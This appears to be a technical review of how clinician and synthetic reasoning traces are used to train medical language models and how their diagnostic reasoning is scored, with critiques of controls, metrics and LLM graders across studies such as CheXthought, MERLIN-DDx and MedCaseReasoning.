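The copy trained on GPT 5.2's traces had lower accuracy than the base model but a higher F1. It recognised about four times as many abnormal images, but it also called two-thirds of the normal images abnormal, compared with about a quarter for the base model. Half the test images were normal, and accuracy fell because the extra false alarms outnumbered the extra detections. Training on the synthetic traces made the model report findings more often, but it did not learn to report the correct ones.

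Mistakes in the traces are one likely cause of the 27-point gap in accuracy. Radiologists who rated traces without knowing who had written them gave GPT 5.2's traces an average of 4.19 out of 5 for factual accuracy and the clinicians' traces 4.88. A model trained on a trace with a false finding learns that finding too. The difference in ratings seems small for such a large gap in accuracy, though, so something else may have contributed, such as a habit of mentioning many possible findings that the scoring software then counted.

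The human and synthetic traces also differ in more than who wrote them. CheXthought's contributors could consult the original report. If GPT 5.2 worked from the image alone, the human traces also had more accurate diagnoses, which could account for much of the difference in results. A fairer test would use only synthetic traces that end in the correct diagnosis, or give GPT 5.2 the report. CheXthought also doesn't include a copy of the model trained only on diagnostic labels, which would show how much the model could learn from correct diagnoses without any reasoning.

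### How far to trust the X-ray scores

The margins of error account for the choice of test images but not for differences between training runs. Two copies trained on identical data can differ because of chance factors in training, such as the order of the examples, and these could easily produce a 1.8-point gap.

The scoring is another source of error. Software extracted the findings from each model's text by matching word patterns. Such software can misread negation ("no consolidation to suggest pneumonia"), hedging and unusual terms, and it may read one copy's style more accurately than another's. The base model's results suggest that the software made errors of this kind. The model was right about 58% of the normal MIMIC images, although Sharma and colleagues say that it classified nearly all MIMIC images as normal, which would have made it right about nearly all the normal ones. Either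 it reported many false findings or the software misread its answers.

Three senior radiologists also rated the reasoning of the trained copies from 1 to 5, and their ratings did not match the accuracy scores. On the MIMIC images, the copy trained on human traces alone received 4.73 for causal support (whether its observations support its conclusions) and 4.36 for factual accuracy, yet the software marked 60% of its diagnoses wrong. The radiologists may have been lenient, or the software may have rejected many acceptable answers. The copy with coordinates was more accurate on both sets of images, but the one without them scored higher for causal support on both.

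Radiologists rated the reasoning from the copy trained on synthetic traces lower than that from both human-trained copies on every measure. For factual accuracy on the NIH images, for example, it scored 3.05, against 4.69 for the copy trained on human traces alone. The radiologists could not include the report-only copy in this comparison because it doesn't write any reasoning.

### A label-only control for hospital codes

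Frick and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of four sizes on the MERLIN-DDx data, once with traces and once with only the correct answers for the same cases. CheXthought lacks this control. The main test was to predict a patient's discharge codes from the admission note. There are hundreds of codes, most of them rare, so the result depends on how one averages scores across them.

Macro-F1 calculates F1 separately for each code and averages the scores, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 pools all the predictions first, so common diseases affect the score most. For example, suppose two models each predict one disease per patient for 100 patients, 90 with pneumonia and 10 with pulmonary embolism. Model A predicts pneumonia for every patient. Model B correctly identifies eight of the ten embolism cases but labels 15 of the pneumonia cases as embolism.

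| | Pneumonia F1 | Embolism F1 | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Model B has a higher macro-F1 than Model A but a lower micro-F1. Both averages are valid, and a hospital would prefer B if it worried more about missing embolisms than about the total number of errors.

Frick and colleagues chose macro-F1 as their main measure. Their results, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

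| Parameters | Macro-F1: untrained | Label-only | With traces | Micro-F1: untrained | Label-only | With traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.1 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 1.2 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
| 8 billion | 5.0 | 11.3 | 13.0 | 19.7 | 44.1 | 39.8 |
| 14 billion | 11.2 | 14.5 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 47.0 | 48.8 |
| 32 billion | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.9 | 33.6 | 47.3 | 50.7 |

Training with the traces added 1.7 to 6.9 points of macro-F1 beyond training on labels alone. Without that comparison, one would have credited the traces with 7.0 to 10.3 points. At 8 billion parameters, training on labels alone produced nearly four-fifths of the improvement. The traces raised micro-F1 at three model sizes but lowered it at 8 billion, the only size at which the team repeated the training. Across three runs at that size, the lowest macro-F1 with traces was above the highest without them, so the small macro-F1 gain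 there is probably real.

Most of the macro-F1 gain came from less common codes. In the three larger models, the traces added 1.6 to 3.1 points on codes that appeared at least 100 times in training, and 3.9 to 6.4 points on codes that appeared 10 to 99 times. The traces didn't consistently help with the patient's main diagnosis. The model with traces included the right code more often at 8 billion parameters (64.8% of cases, versus 62.1% without traces), but less often at 14 billion (65.4% versus 67.1%) and 32 billion (67.5% versus 70.9%). If the hip patient's main problem was pneumonia, the traces might have helped more with her less common secondary conditions than with the pneumonia.

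Results were also mixed on a separate test in which the models ranked possible diagnoses. After training on traces, the 32-billion-parameter model put the confirmed diagnosis first less often (36.0% of cases, down from 50.5%) but in the top three more often (76.8%, up from 70.3%). The label-only copy put it first in 27.9% of cases, but it answered in the required format in only about 46%, so the comparison mainly shows that it no longer used that format reliably.

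### Stricter filtering

Frick and colleagues also tested how strictly to filter the traces, using the 8-billion-parameter model and a separate set of cases. Macro-F1 was 9.5 with labels alone, 10.3 with unfiltered traces, 11.2 with traces that met half of each threshold and 12.9 with traces that met the full thresholds. When a trace failed the filter, the model trained on the label instead, so the strictest filter gave the best result with the fewest traces.

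The software's corrections may have left some traces with answers that contradict their reasoning, and strict filtering may have helped the model by removing the worst of these mismatches. Better reasoning in the remaining traces could also explain the improvement, but the clinicians who rated the traces found no sign that the filter selects for it.

Duplicating the coding examples in the training data, a much simpler change, raised the label-only macro-F1 score from 9.5 to 12.5, almost as high as strictly filtered traces without duplication. Combining duplication with strictly filtered traces raised it to 16.0, so the traces still helped. But the team trained each version only once, and macro-F1 varied by more than a point between repeated runs of their main 8-billion-parameter model, so the smaller differences between versions are uncertain.

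Language models wrote all of these traces, so the results are not direct evidence about clinicians' reasoning. All three models that wrote them were larger than the 8-billion-parameter model, which may have learned medical knowledge from the traces rather than a way of reasoning. Shuffled traces would help separate the two, because they would keep general knowledge about a disease but no longer fit the patient.

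### Case reports

The traces in MedCaseReasoning contain clinicians' own reasons. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on them and tested the models on 897 held-back case reports. They also used 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), where specialists work through a difficult diagnosis. Ten-attempt accuracy counts a case as correct if any of ten separate answers is right. The table shows percentages before and after training:

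| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Clinicians' reasons mentioned | NEJM, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason-8B | 24.8 → 30.3 | 38.2 → 50.1 | 40.7 → 52.2 | 16.9 → 17.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 → 27.8 | 33.2 → 47.9 | 45.1 → 48.5 | 7.0 → 16.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.4 → 24.9 | 28.7 → 42.5 | 32.4 → 48.6 | 7.0 → 12.9 |

The abstract gives average relative gains of 29% in accuracy and 41% in the share of clinicians' reasons mentioned. The detailed results imply that these figures are swapped, with gains of about 41% in ten-attempt accuracy and 29% in the reasons mentioned. Relative gains also sound larger than they are when the starting point is low. On a single attempt, which is closer to how someone would use a model, accuracy rose by 5.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

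These improvements are real, and those on the NEJM cases show that the models learned more than the quirks of one dataset. But Wu and colleagues report no label-only control. Case reports favour rare diseases, so a model could learn from the diagnoses alone to consider rare diseases more often, which would also help on the NEJM cases. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, labels supplied most of the gain for a model of about this size. The tasks differ too much to apply the same proportion here, but labels very likely contributed something.

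MedReason-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on synthetic medical reasoning, allows a rough comparison between clinicians' traces and synthetic ones. On a single attempt at the NEJM cases, Llama trained on the case reports and MedReason without that training both scored 16.9%. On Wu and colleagues' own test cases, Llama trained on the case reports scored 27.8% and MedReason scored 24.8%. The two models learned from different patients, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it provides no evidence that clinicians' reasoning transfers better to unfamiliar cases than synthetic reasoning does.

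### Intensive care

Contreras and colleagues built the ICU-REACT dataset with 19 intensive care clinicians. Their main claim is that what models learn from it transfers to other tests. They report that their Clin-REACT models consistently outperformed the models they started from on five tests of clinical reasoning, only one of which came from ICU-REACT.

The group's published figures mostly support this. The model card for the 14-billion-parameter version, iheallab's *Clin-REACT-14B*, lists gains of 1.8 to 7.4 points across all five tests. The card for the larger version, iheallab's *Clin-REACT-31B*, lists gains of 1.9 to 4.2 points on four tests and a fall from 77.6 to 75.5 on the fifth. The fifth is a script concordance test, which involves judging how much a new finding should change one's opinion of a hypothesis. The test has 174 cases, so a fall of 2.1 points could be chance. Still,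 it is an exception to "consistently", and it involves a skill that clinicians' traces might be expected to teach.

The largest gain outside ICU-REACT's own cases was 7.4 points, on an emergency medicine test with only 72 cases. On the two largest tests, with 1,254 and 934 cases, the gains were between 1.8 and 3.7 points. These figures make a modest improvement outside intensive care plausible, but the cards compare each Clin-REACT model only with its starting point and with other companies' models. A copy trained on the same intensive care cases without the clinicians' reasoning might have improved as much.

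### Guidance on where to look

Pathology-CoT tests one part of the trace, the pathologist's choice of regions. Wang and colleagues compared three conditions using several vision-language models. In the first, the model saw only a small image of the whole slide. In the second, it also saw magnified regions chosen by a detector they had trained on pathologists' viewing behaviour. In the third, the regions came instead from a senior pathologist's actual viewing.

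| Gain over no guidance, in percentage points | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned regions | 11.8 | 17.9 | 9.2 |
| Pathologist's own regions | 11.9 | 19.1 | 7.1 |

The detector did about as well as the pathologist, which supports the claim that it learned where to look. This result doesn't show how much an expert's choice of regions adds to diagnostic accuracy, because the unguided models never saw any part of the slide magnified. Individual cancer cells are invisible in the small image, so almost any magnified tissue might have helped. The missing control is the same number of regions at the same magnification, chosen at random or by the model itself. Wang and colleagues did let models choose their own regions and found that these overlapped poorly with the pathologist's, but they measured only the overlap in that comparison, not diagnostic accuracy.

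The averages also hide differences between models. With the learned regions, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 61.5%, but its recall fell from 91.7% to 77.8%, so it missed more cancers.

The headline figures are also inconsistent with one another. For the best version of the system, Wang and colleagues report a recall of 100%, a precision of 84.5% and an accuracy of 75.4%. With perfect recall, every error must be a false alarm, so false alarms would make up 24.6% of all slides and 15.5% of the slides that the system called positive. That would require the system to call more slides positive than there were slides. The three figures must therefore come from different counts, perhaps of slides and of lymph nodes, which makes the size of the improvement hard to judge.

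### Stepwise diagnosis from an orchestrating program

A program can also make a model work through a case in steps. The most prominent example is Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, which the company described in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* presents it as a virtual panel of physicians with different approaches who work together on a case, and describes tests of existing general-purpose models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, on 304 NEJM cases. The orchestrator supplies the procedure, so the stepwise behaviour doesn't have to come from training on clinicians' traces. The models may still have learned from clinicians' published reasoning during their general training.

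The test starts with a short summary of the patient. The system then has to ask questions and order tests, and a second model reveals a finding only if the system asks for it. For the hip patient, the summary might mention breathlessness after an operation, but the swollen calf would stay hidden until the system asked about her legs. The score depends on both the diagnosis and the cost of the tests, which discourages ordering every test.

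According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the orchestrator found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases and in 80% of a separate set from emergency departments. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the orchestrator was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. In practice, general physicians would refer many such patients to specialists. Both sets of cases were simulations, and Microsoft plans a hospital study.

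The 83% is not directly comparable with the 17.9% that the best of Wu and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored on NEJM cases in a single attempt, because those models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and received the whole case at once. The orchestrator's result does show that a system can reach high accuracy through a sequence of clinical steps without a dedicated set of clinicians' traces. A developer who wants stepwise diagnosis should therefore test traces against a good procedure as well as against labels. To measure what the procedure adds, the developer should compare the same model with and without it, giving both versions the same chance to ask for findings.

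### What an accuracy gain says about the three claims

A gain in accuracy is weak evidence that a model's steps agree with clinicians' steps, so researchers have to score the steps directly. Among Wu and colleagues' models, Llama had the largest rise in single-attempt accuracy but by far the smallest rise in the share of clinicians' reasons it mentioned. In CheXthought, adding coordinates made the diagnoses more accurate, but the rating for causal support fell slightly.

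Accuracy can provide a little more evidence about responsiveness. A model that gives every patient the same answer can still score well if one disease is common, but it cannot have a high macro-F1 across many diseases. A model with a high macro-F1 must therefore vary its answers with something in the case. That something could be a shortcut, such as an image feature specific to one hospital, and the usual controls would not reveal this because the label-only and report-only copies receive the same images.

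Even a perfect set of controls would not show whether the model's diagnosis depends on the steps it writes. Suppose a copy trained on matching traces beat every other copy. Learning to write about the hip patient's calf might have made the model better at noticing swollen calves, and it could then diagnose her directly from the case description, whatever it wrote in step 4. The traces would have improved the training, but the written steps would play no part in her diagnosis. In the two systems that look or ask before answering, the choice of a region or question can affect the diagnosis because it determines what evidence they receive. But the reasons they give may not have influenced that choice.

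## Scoring a model's steps against clinicians' steps

Scoring a model's steps directly takes four stages:

1. Split the model's chain of thought into separate steps.
2. Match each step to a reference, such as a clinician's list of reasons for the same case.
3. Score how many of the model's steps are correct and how many of the clinician's reasons are missing.
4. Check the scorer, which is usually a language model, against clinicians.

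### Recall and precision for one patient

Suppose a clinician gives five reasons for the plan for the hip patient, and a model writes seven steps. Three of them match:

| Clinician's reason | Model's matching step |
|---|---|
| The recent operation makes a clot more likely | "Surgery ten days ago raises the risk of a clot" |
| Fever, productive cough and consolidation fit pneumonia | "Fever, cough and consolidation suggest pneumonia" |
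| Pneumonia does not explain the swollen, tender calf | None |
| A clot in the leg could have reached the lung | None |
| A CT scan must exclude embolism | "Order a CT scan to rule out embolism" |

The model's other four steps have no counterpart on the clinician's list:

- "A fast heart rate fits either condition."
- "Shallow breathing after surgery makes pneumonia more likely."
- "She may need antibiotics that work against hospital bacteria."
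- "Both calves are normal."

The two basic scores are:

recall = matched reasons / clinician's reasons = 3/5 = 60%

precision = matched steps / model's steps = 3/7 = 43%

Precision makes this model look worse than it is. Its remarks about heart rate and shallow breathing are valid, but the clinician didn't mention them. Its remark about antibiotics is reasonable but concerns treatment. Only the last step is false. A scorer who checked each step against the patient's record and medical knowledge, instead of the clinician's list, would pass six of the seven steps, or 86%.

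The model's 60% recall overstates how well it reasoned. Both reasons it missed depend on the calf, the best clue to a clot, and its one false step contradicts that clue. Missing any other two reasons would have given the same recall.

The score also depends on how the scorer splits the text into reasons. If the scorer counted the two reasons about the calf as one, the clinician would have four reasons and the model's recall would rise to 75%, even though neither text had changed.

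### Recall of the reasons in case reports

For MedCaseReasoning, Wu and colleagues measure only recall. A case report may not list every good reason, so they don't penalise a model for adding others. They use OpenAI's o4-mini to check whether each reason given in the report appears in the model's trace. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recall, at 64.2%, followed by QwQ-32B at 59.0%. Wu and colleagues could not score OpenAI's o3 because OpenAI does not release the model's full reasoning.

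Each model answered every case ten times, and the scorer favoured the models by using a trace that led to a correct answer whenever there was one. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 32.0% of single attempts, but at least one of its ten answers was right in 48.0% of cases, so its recall on a typical attempt is probably lower than the measured 64.2%.

The reasons models left out were often the ones that distinguish similar diseases. One model diagnosed Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, in a patient who had adult-onset Still's disease, a rare inflammatory condition. The authors had ruled out the infection because the rash was salmon-coloured and got worse when the fever rose, but the model's trace did not mention this.

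Recall also doesn't penalize mistakes. For the liver transplant patient with schizophrenia, a fine-tuned Llama model ruled out rejection of the new liver because the patient's level of tacrolimus, an anti-rejection drug, was low. A low level makes rejection more likely. The trace still scored three out of three because it mentioned all three of the authors' reasons.

Shen and colleagues compared a newer general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-5.0, with MedGuideX-9B, which they trained on guidelines. MedGuideX had higher recall, mentioning 62.8% of the case authors' reasons compared with 50.8% for GPT-5.0. But GPT-5.0 diagnosed 55.0% of the cases correctly, compared with 41.4% for MedGuideX. These recall figures may not be comparable with DeepSeek-R1's, because Shen and colleagues did their own scoring.

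Two physicians also compared the models' explanations for 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They preferred MedGuideX's explanation for completeness 36 times and GPT-5.0's three times, but split almost evenly on conciseness, 17 to 16. The choice of cases favoured MedGuideX, so these counts overstate its usual advantage.

In another test, Shen and colleagues scored both a model's recommendation and the steps it took through a guideline. To get credit for its steps, the model had to identify the decisive facts about the patient, apply the right rule with any exceptions, and reach the correct action. MedGuideX recommended the correct action in 68.3% of 300 cases, but two language models acting as judges credited its written steps in only 58.9% and 60.1%. About one in eight correct recommendations therefore came with an explanation that did not properly support it.

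### Observations, and what they count for

For chest X-rays, Fan, Liang and colleagues designed RadRScore, which combines recall and precision with a check on the facts. GPT-4o compares the observations in a model's text with the radiologist's report and with a reference, which is the chain of reasoning it had assembled from that report. The score is the average of three measures:

- **Factuality** is the same measure as in ChestX-Reasoner's process reward.
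- **Completeness** is the share of the reference's observations that the model includes, which is recall.
- **Effectiveness** is the share of the model's observations that are in the reference, which is precision.

The earlier example of that reward had four observations: consolidation, normal heart size, no rib fracture and, falsely, fluid around the lung. If the reference contains only "consolidation" and "no fluid around the lung", factuality is still 3/4, completeness is 1/2 and effectiveness is 1/4, so the RadRScore is 0.50. The true remark about the heart lowers effectiveness as much as the false one about fluid, and only factuality distinguishes between them.

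The reference is reasonably good. Radiologists rated samples on a scale from −10 to 10, with averages between 7.3 and 8.0, and Fan, Liang and colleagues removed test examples that scored below 5 on any measure. But a language model that had already been given the answer chose which observations were necessary.

RadRScore also barely measures how the observations lead to the diagnosis. A model could list the right observations, draw the wrong conclusion from each, and still score almost as well. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by matching sets of three items: a diagnosis, a piece of evidence, and whether the evidence supports or counts against the diagnosis. The hip patient's calf would appear twice, once in favour of embolism and once against pneumonia. A model that mentioned the calf as a sign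 of pneumonia would get no credit for it. The paper's test, CPC-Bench, calculates recall and precision on these sets, using experts' published discussions of NEJM cases.

### Rubrics for the whole explanation

A rubric grades an explanation's qualities without needing a matching step for each reason. Medical educators developed R-IDEA to grade doctors' notes about patients. It awards up to ten points for a summary that interprets the findings, a differential diagnosis, and explanations of the leading diagnosis and the alternatives. R-IDEA works well for the hip patient, because a note that said only "pneumonia" would lose points for ignoring embolism. But it mainly measures how fully the writer explains the reasoning. A carefully argued note could score well even if it assumed that both her calves were normal, when one is swollen.

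In CLEVER (Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review), doctors compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which, and choose the one they prefer for factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness. Their choices can show which model doctors prefer, but not which step went wrong or whether either answer resembles what a clinician would have written.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026) addresses two weaknesses of simple matching. Its five-point scale for completeness gives the lowest score to an explanation that leaves out several critical components, such as a decisive finding or a diagnosis too dangerous to miss, and the highest to one that covers everything the case requires or uses "clinically defensible equivalents". Under this rubric, omitting the calf would lower the model's score more than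 omitting a minor point, and a sound alternative route would earn full credit. But someone has to decide what is critical and what is equivalent, and clinicians may disagree about both.

### Points that a reader can trace to their source

A clinician's reasons can be wrong or out of date. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by linking every medical claim in their scoring criteria to the passage that supports it, usually in a guideline. If the guideline changes, they can find the criteria that need revision.

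Their Med Evidence Bench has 1,536 items in Chinese. Physicians divided each expected answer into separate criteria and weighted them by clinical importance. A model's score is its share of the available points, and it gets nothing for an item if it makes a safety-critical error. Ten models took the test:

| Type of item | Number | What the model receives | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question about a recommendation | 0.975–0.997 |
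| Standardised scenario | 852 | A specific question and the facts needed to answer it | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real-world scenario | 365 | A complete laboratory report, without being told what the problem is | 0.182–0.447 |

For the real-world items, Zhao and colleagues scored each stage of the reasoning separately. In one item, the task is to estimate a patient's risk of liver scarring from fatty liver disease. A full answer would pick out the relevant results, calculate a risk index, cite a guideline that uses the index, apply its threshold to the patient and recommend what to do next. The ten models' average scores across all the real-world items were:

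| Stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| Identify the relevant information | 0.770 |
| Calculate an index or score | 0.392 |
| Match the findings to published evidence | 0.165 |
| Apply the evidence to the patient | 0.366 |
| Recommend the next step | 0.160 |

A sixth score, for avoiding a list of serious errors, averaged 0.955.

The models usually identified the abnormal results but rarely did everything the physicians expected with them. The score for matching evidence exaggerates the problem, because it required models to name their source, usually a Chinese guideline, when the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. Every model scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it, so models probably used some rules without naming them. Unnamed sources can't explain the low score for recommendations. Zhao and colleagues did not give the test to physicians, so it is unclear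 how far 0.160 is below a doctor's score.

### Scoring without a clinician's reference

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, score reasoning without comparing it to any clinician's. In their framework, MedTraj, the language model Qwen3-32B writes the traces, which they call trajectories, and the smaller Qwen3-8B judges them. The judge rates how well the steps connect, how well evidence supports them, how much is invented, whether any steps are missing, and whether the conclusion follows. The framework combines these and a few other ratings into one value:

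value = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (merits − faults)))

Merits and faults are each weighted averages between 0 and 1. One-tenth of the merits depends on whether the final answer is correct, so the value doesn't measure the reasoning alone.

Zhu and colleagues tested the value by damaging good trajectories. Inserting irrelevant steps, or replacing steps with some from another case, lowered it by 27–51%. Deleting key steps, or multiplying numbers by a factor between 2 and 10, lowered it by only 4–7%. In the hip patient's trace, these last two changes could remove the step about her calf or turn a heart rate of 108 into an impossible 540, and a clinician would consider either a serious fault.

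The formula may be partly responsible, because it is almost flat near the top. If merits minus faults fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the value would fall only from 0.9999 to 0.993. This also helps explain why the trajectories that Zhu and colleagues call "coherent but wrong" had an average value of 0.942, even though the judge estimated that about 42% of their assertions were invented or unsupported. This group made up 12.4% of the 87,000 trajectories they generated.

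Three geriatricians rated 300 trajectories for comparison. The rankings from two of them agreed modestly with MedTraj's on every quality except how much the model had invented (Kendall's tau was 0.28–0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). Agreement was weaker for the third doctor. It was also weaker for all three on invention, which the formula penalizes most heavily.

### Radiologists' ratings of human and machine traces

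Human raters can judge a trace against the image itself. Sharma and colleagues chose 300 X-rays from CheXthought, half of them normal, and had three language models write traces for them. Three senior radiologists who had not contributed to the dataset then rated the human and machine traces from 1 to 5 without knowing their source:

| | Clinicians | GPT 5.2 | MedGemma 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
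| Covers the findings | 4.67 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 4.03 |
| Conclusions follow from observations | 4.84 | 4.37 | 3.99 | 4.26 |
| Factually correct | 4.88 | 4.19 | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Places findings correctly | 4.88 | 3.79 | 4.34 | 3.50 |
| Overall | 4.81 | 4.14 | 4.13 | 3.89 |

The clinicians' traces were better than GPT 5.2's on every measure. Accuracy in locating findings accounts for about two-fifths of the overall gap. GPT 5.2 located findings less accurately on abnormal X-rays (3.42), where location matters most, than on normal ones (4.20).

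Some of the clinicians' advantage may come from how the dataset was made. Their traces followed CheXthought's seven-part template, and the models received the same template as an instruction. This makes the formats comparable, but the clinicians had written about 200 traces each on average, so most had far more practice with the template. They could also open the original report, and they had corrected their transcripts. The ratings therefore compare models with prepared, edited accounts, which are likely to be better than what a radiologist would say unaided on a first look.

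The radiologists did not always agree with one another either. Sharma and colleagues describe the agreement as high, but the share of ratings within one point of each other on a five-point scale ranged from 45%, which is low, to 98%.

### How far to trust an automatic scorer

Clinicians' time is too expensive for them to score every trace, so most of these methods rely on a language model. Such models do well at simple matching. A physician who reviewed o4-mini's decisions for Wu and colleagues agreed with 84 of 89, although seeing the model's decisions could have encouraged agreement.

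Zhao and colleagues ran a stronger check, in which three physicians graded 1,296 criteria themselves. The automatic grader's macro-F1 against their majority vote was 0.930. The physicians' macro-F1 averaged 0.904 when each was compared with the other two, with a fourth physician settling disagreements. The two figures use different reference judgments, so they don't show that the grader is better than a physician. All the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

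Agreement was lowest on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient. The grader's kappa was 0.70, and individual physicians' kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. Applying the evidence takes more judgement than any other part of the reasoning, and physicians' disagreement about it limits how precisely an automatic scorer can be checked against them.

Length can also raise a score. Adding text to a trace can never lower its recall, and Wu and colleagues found that models with longer traces had higher recall (a correlation of 0.79), though this could be because better models write more. Zhao and colleagues tested length more directly by asking two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. Scores rose by 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer was about 1,400 characters longer in the detailed version than in the concise one. At that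 rate, its score would rise by about 0.08, nearly a third of the gap between the best and worst models on the real-world items. Some of the extra text was probably useful, and adjusting for length didn't change the models' ranking on those items.

A trace's style can also affect its score. In Med Evidence Bench, a model can gain points by habitually naming its sources. MedTraj's judge was much more sensitive to disorder than to false numbers, so a well-organised trace with a wrong measurement could still score well. Zhao and colleagues warn that a language model used as a grader may share the biases of the models it grades. Using two judges only partly solves this. The two that scored MedGuideX's written routes gave very similar results, but both were OpenAI models and could have made the same mistakes.

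Developers can find such weaknesses by deliberately introducing faults and checking whether the scorer detects them, as Zhu and colleagues did. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* describes a similar test called C2-Faith, which deletes parts of a chain of reasoning. For the hip patient, a developer could remove the step about the calf, reverse it, or reword it without changing its meaning. A good scorer would lower the score in the first two cases and keep it the same in the third.

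CheXthought's readers often gave quite different accounts of the same X-ray, so a model could match one expert closely and another poorly, whatever the scoring method. Collecting several clinicians' judgments helps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes ER-Reason, a test with 2,555 physician annotations for 787 questions about how new evidence should change a diagnosis, or about three per question. Developers could also score one clinician's reasons against another's. If two experts each mentioned 60% of the other's reasons, a model with a recall of 60% would agree with them as well as they agreed with each other.

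### Imitating an expert

Even a perfect scorer would establish only agreement, because a model can produce text like a clinician's by imitation.

In 2024, researchers prompted GPT-4 to answer medical exam questions by narrowing a differential diagnosis, by intuition, by analysis, or by Bayesian reasoning. Two worked examples in the prompt were enough for it to adopt each clinical style. Accuracy was between 72% and 78% with these prompts and 76% with an ordinary chain of thought, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 might be explaining its answers afterwards in whatever style the prompt requested, but the results would look the same if it had really used four methods that worked about equally well. The explanations did contain some useful information, since 65% of those for wrong answers had errors of logic or fact, compared with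 18% of those for right answers.

Buckley and colleagues' Dr. CaBot imitates experts much more thoroughly. It writes discussions in the style of the specialists in NEJM's case conferences. The version that physicians evaluated used OpenAI's o3 without further training. For each new case, the system finds two similar ones in a collection of more than 6,000, gives o3 the experts' discussions of them, and tells it to reproduce the style. The model can then search 1.6 million abstracts of medical papers up to 25 times. For the spoken version, Buckley and colleagues told the model to say "uh" and "um". They refined the system on nine cases using physicians' feedback, and they discouraged bullet points and left out concluding sections to match the published format.

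Five physicians then read 31 pairs of discussions, each with one by CaBot and one by the original expert, and tried to tell which was which. They labelled only 16 of the 62 texts correctly (26%), whereas guessing would have got about half right. Each pair needed only one decision, so the result amounts to about 8 correct out of 31, and guessing would do that badly only about 0.5% of the time. The physicians apparently noticed a difference but took CaBot's text for the human one, although Buckley and colleagues conclude that they could not distinguish the two. One physician wrote that CaBot's discussion had "human speech patterns" and the expert's had "AI speech patterns". On the 22 cases they also rated for quality, the physicians scored CaBot higher on all four measures, including how well it justified each diagnosis.

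The discussion that impressed the physicians may differ from the reasoning that produced the diagnosis. The o3 model writes a chain of thought before its answer, but the physicians saw only the polished answer. Their ratings therefore don't measure whether CaBot reached its diagnosis by the argument it presented.

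## Testing whether the diagnosis responds to the right findings

A model that imitates clinicians well could score highly for agreement with them even if its diagnoses depend little on the patient's findings. Testers can change those findings to test how the diagnosis responds.

### Changing one finding at a time

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a finding and write down, before running the model, what clinical reasoning says should change: which steps, which diagnosis and which next test.
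2. Change that finding and nothing else.
3. Make another version of the case with a change that should not matter.
4. Give the model each version in a separate session, then compare its steps and its diagnosis with those for the original case.

The expectation has to come first because a fluent explanation can make almost any answer look reasonable afterwards.

*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) has a language model edit cases by negating, removing, inserting, intensifying, weakening or replacing a finding. The model must leave the rest of the text unchanged, so that only one finding differs. Negating a finding is a different test from removing it. If the hip patient's notes record that both calves are normal, a clot becomes less likely, but if they include nothing about her calves, a good clinician would examine them.

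The Wells rule, a points score for suspected pulmonary embolism, can supply the expected answers for this patient. She gets 3 points for the signs of a clot in her calf, 1.5 for surgery in the past four weeks and 1.5 for a heart rate above 100, a total of 6.0. She doesn't get the 3 points for embolism being the most likely diagnosis, because pneumonia is more likely.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines for England, uses a threshold of 4 points. Doctors order CT angiography next if the score is above 4, and a D-dimer test first if it is 4 or below. The American guideline described earlier has the same two branches but separates them at an estimated probability of 50%.

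The table compares a model that follows the rule with one that uses a shortcut. The second model diagnoses pneumonia whenever it finds fever and consolidation, diagnoses embolism in all other breathless patients, and always orders a CT scan.

| Change to the case | Wells score | Model that follows the rule | Model with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | Pneumonia most likely; CT scan | Pneumonia most likely; CT scan |
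| Both calves normal | 3.0 | Pneumonia most likely; D-dimer | Pneumonia most likely; CT scan |
| Heart rate of 88 | 4.5 | Pneumonia most likely; CT scan | Pneumonia most likely; CT scan |
| No fever, cough or consolidation | 9.0 | Embolism most likely; CT scan | Embolism most likely; CT scan |
| Different hospital | 6.0 | Pneumonia most likely; CT scan | Pneumonia most likely; CT scan |

The shortcut gives the right answer in four of the five versions and fails in the one with normal calves. A tester who only removed the signs of pneumonia would conclude that the model responds properly.

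The slower heart rate lowers the patient's score to 4.5, but she still needs the scan. A model that writes out its calculation should change the calculation even though its recommendation stays the same, so testers should compare the steps as well as the recommendation.

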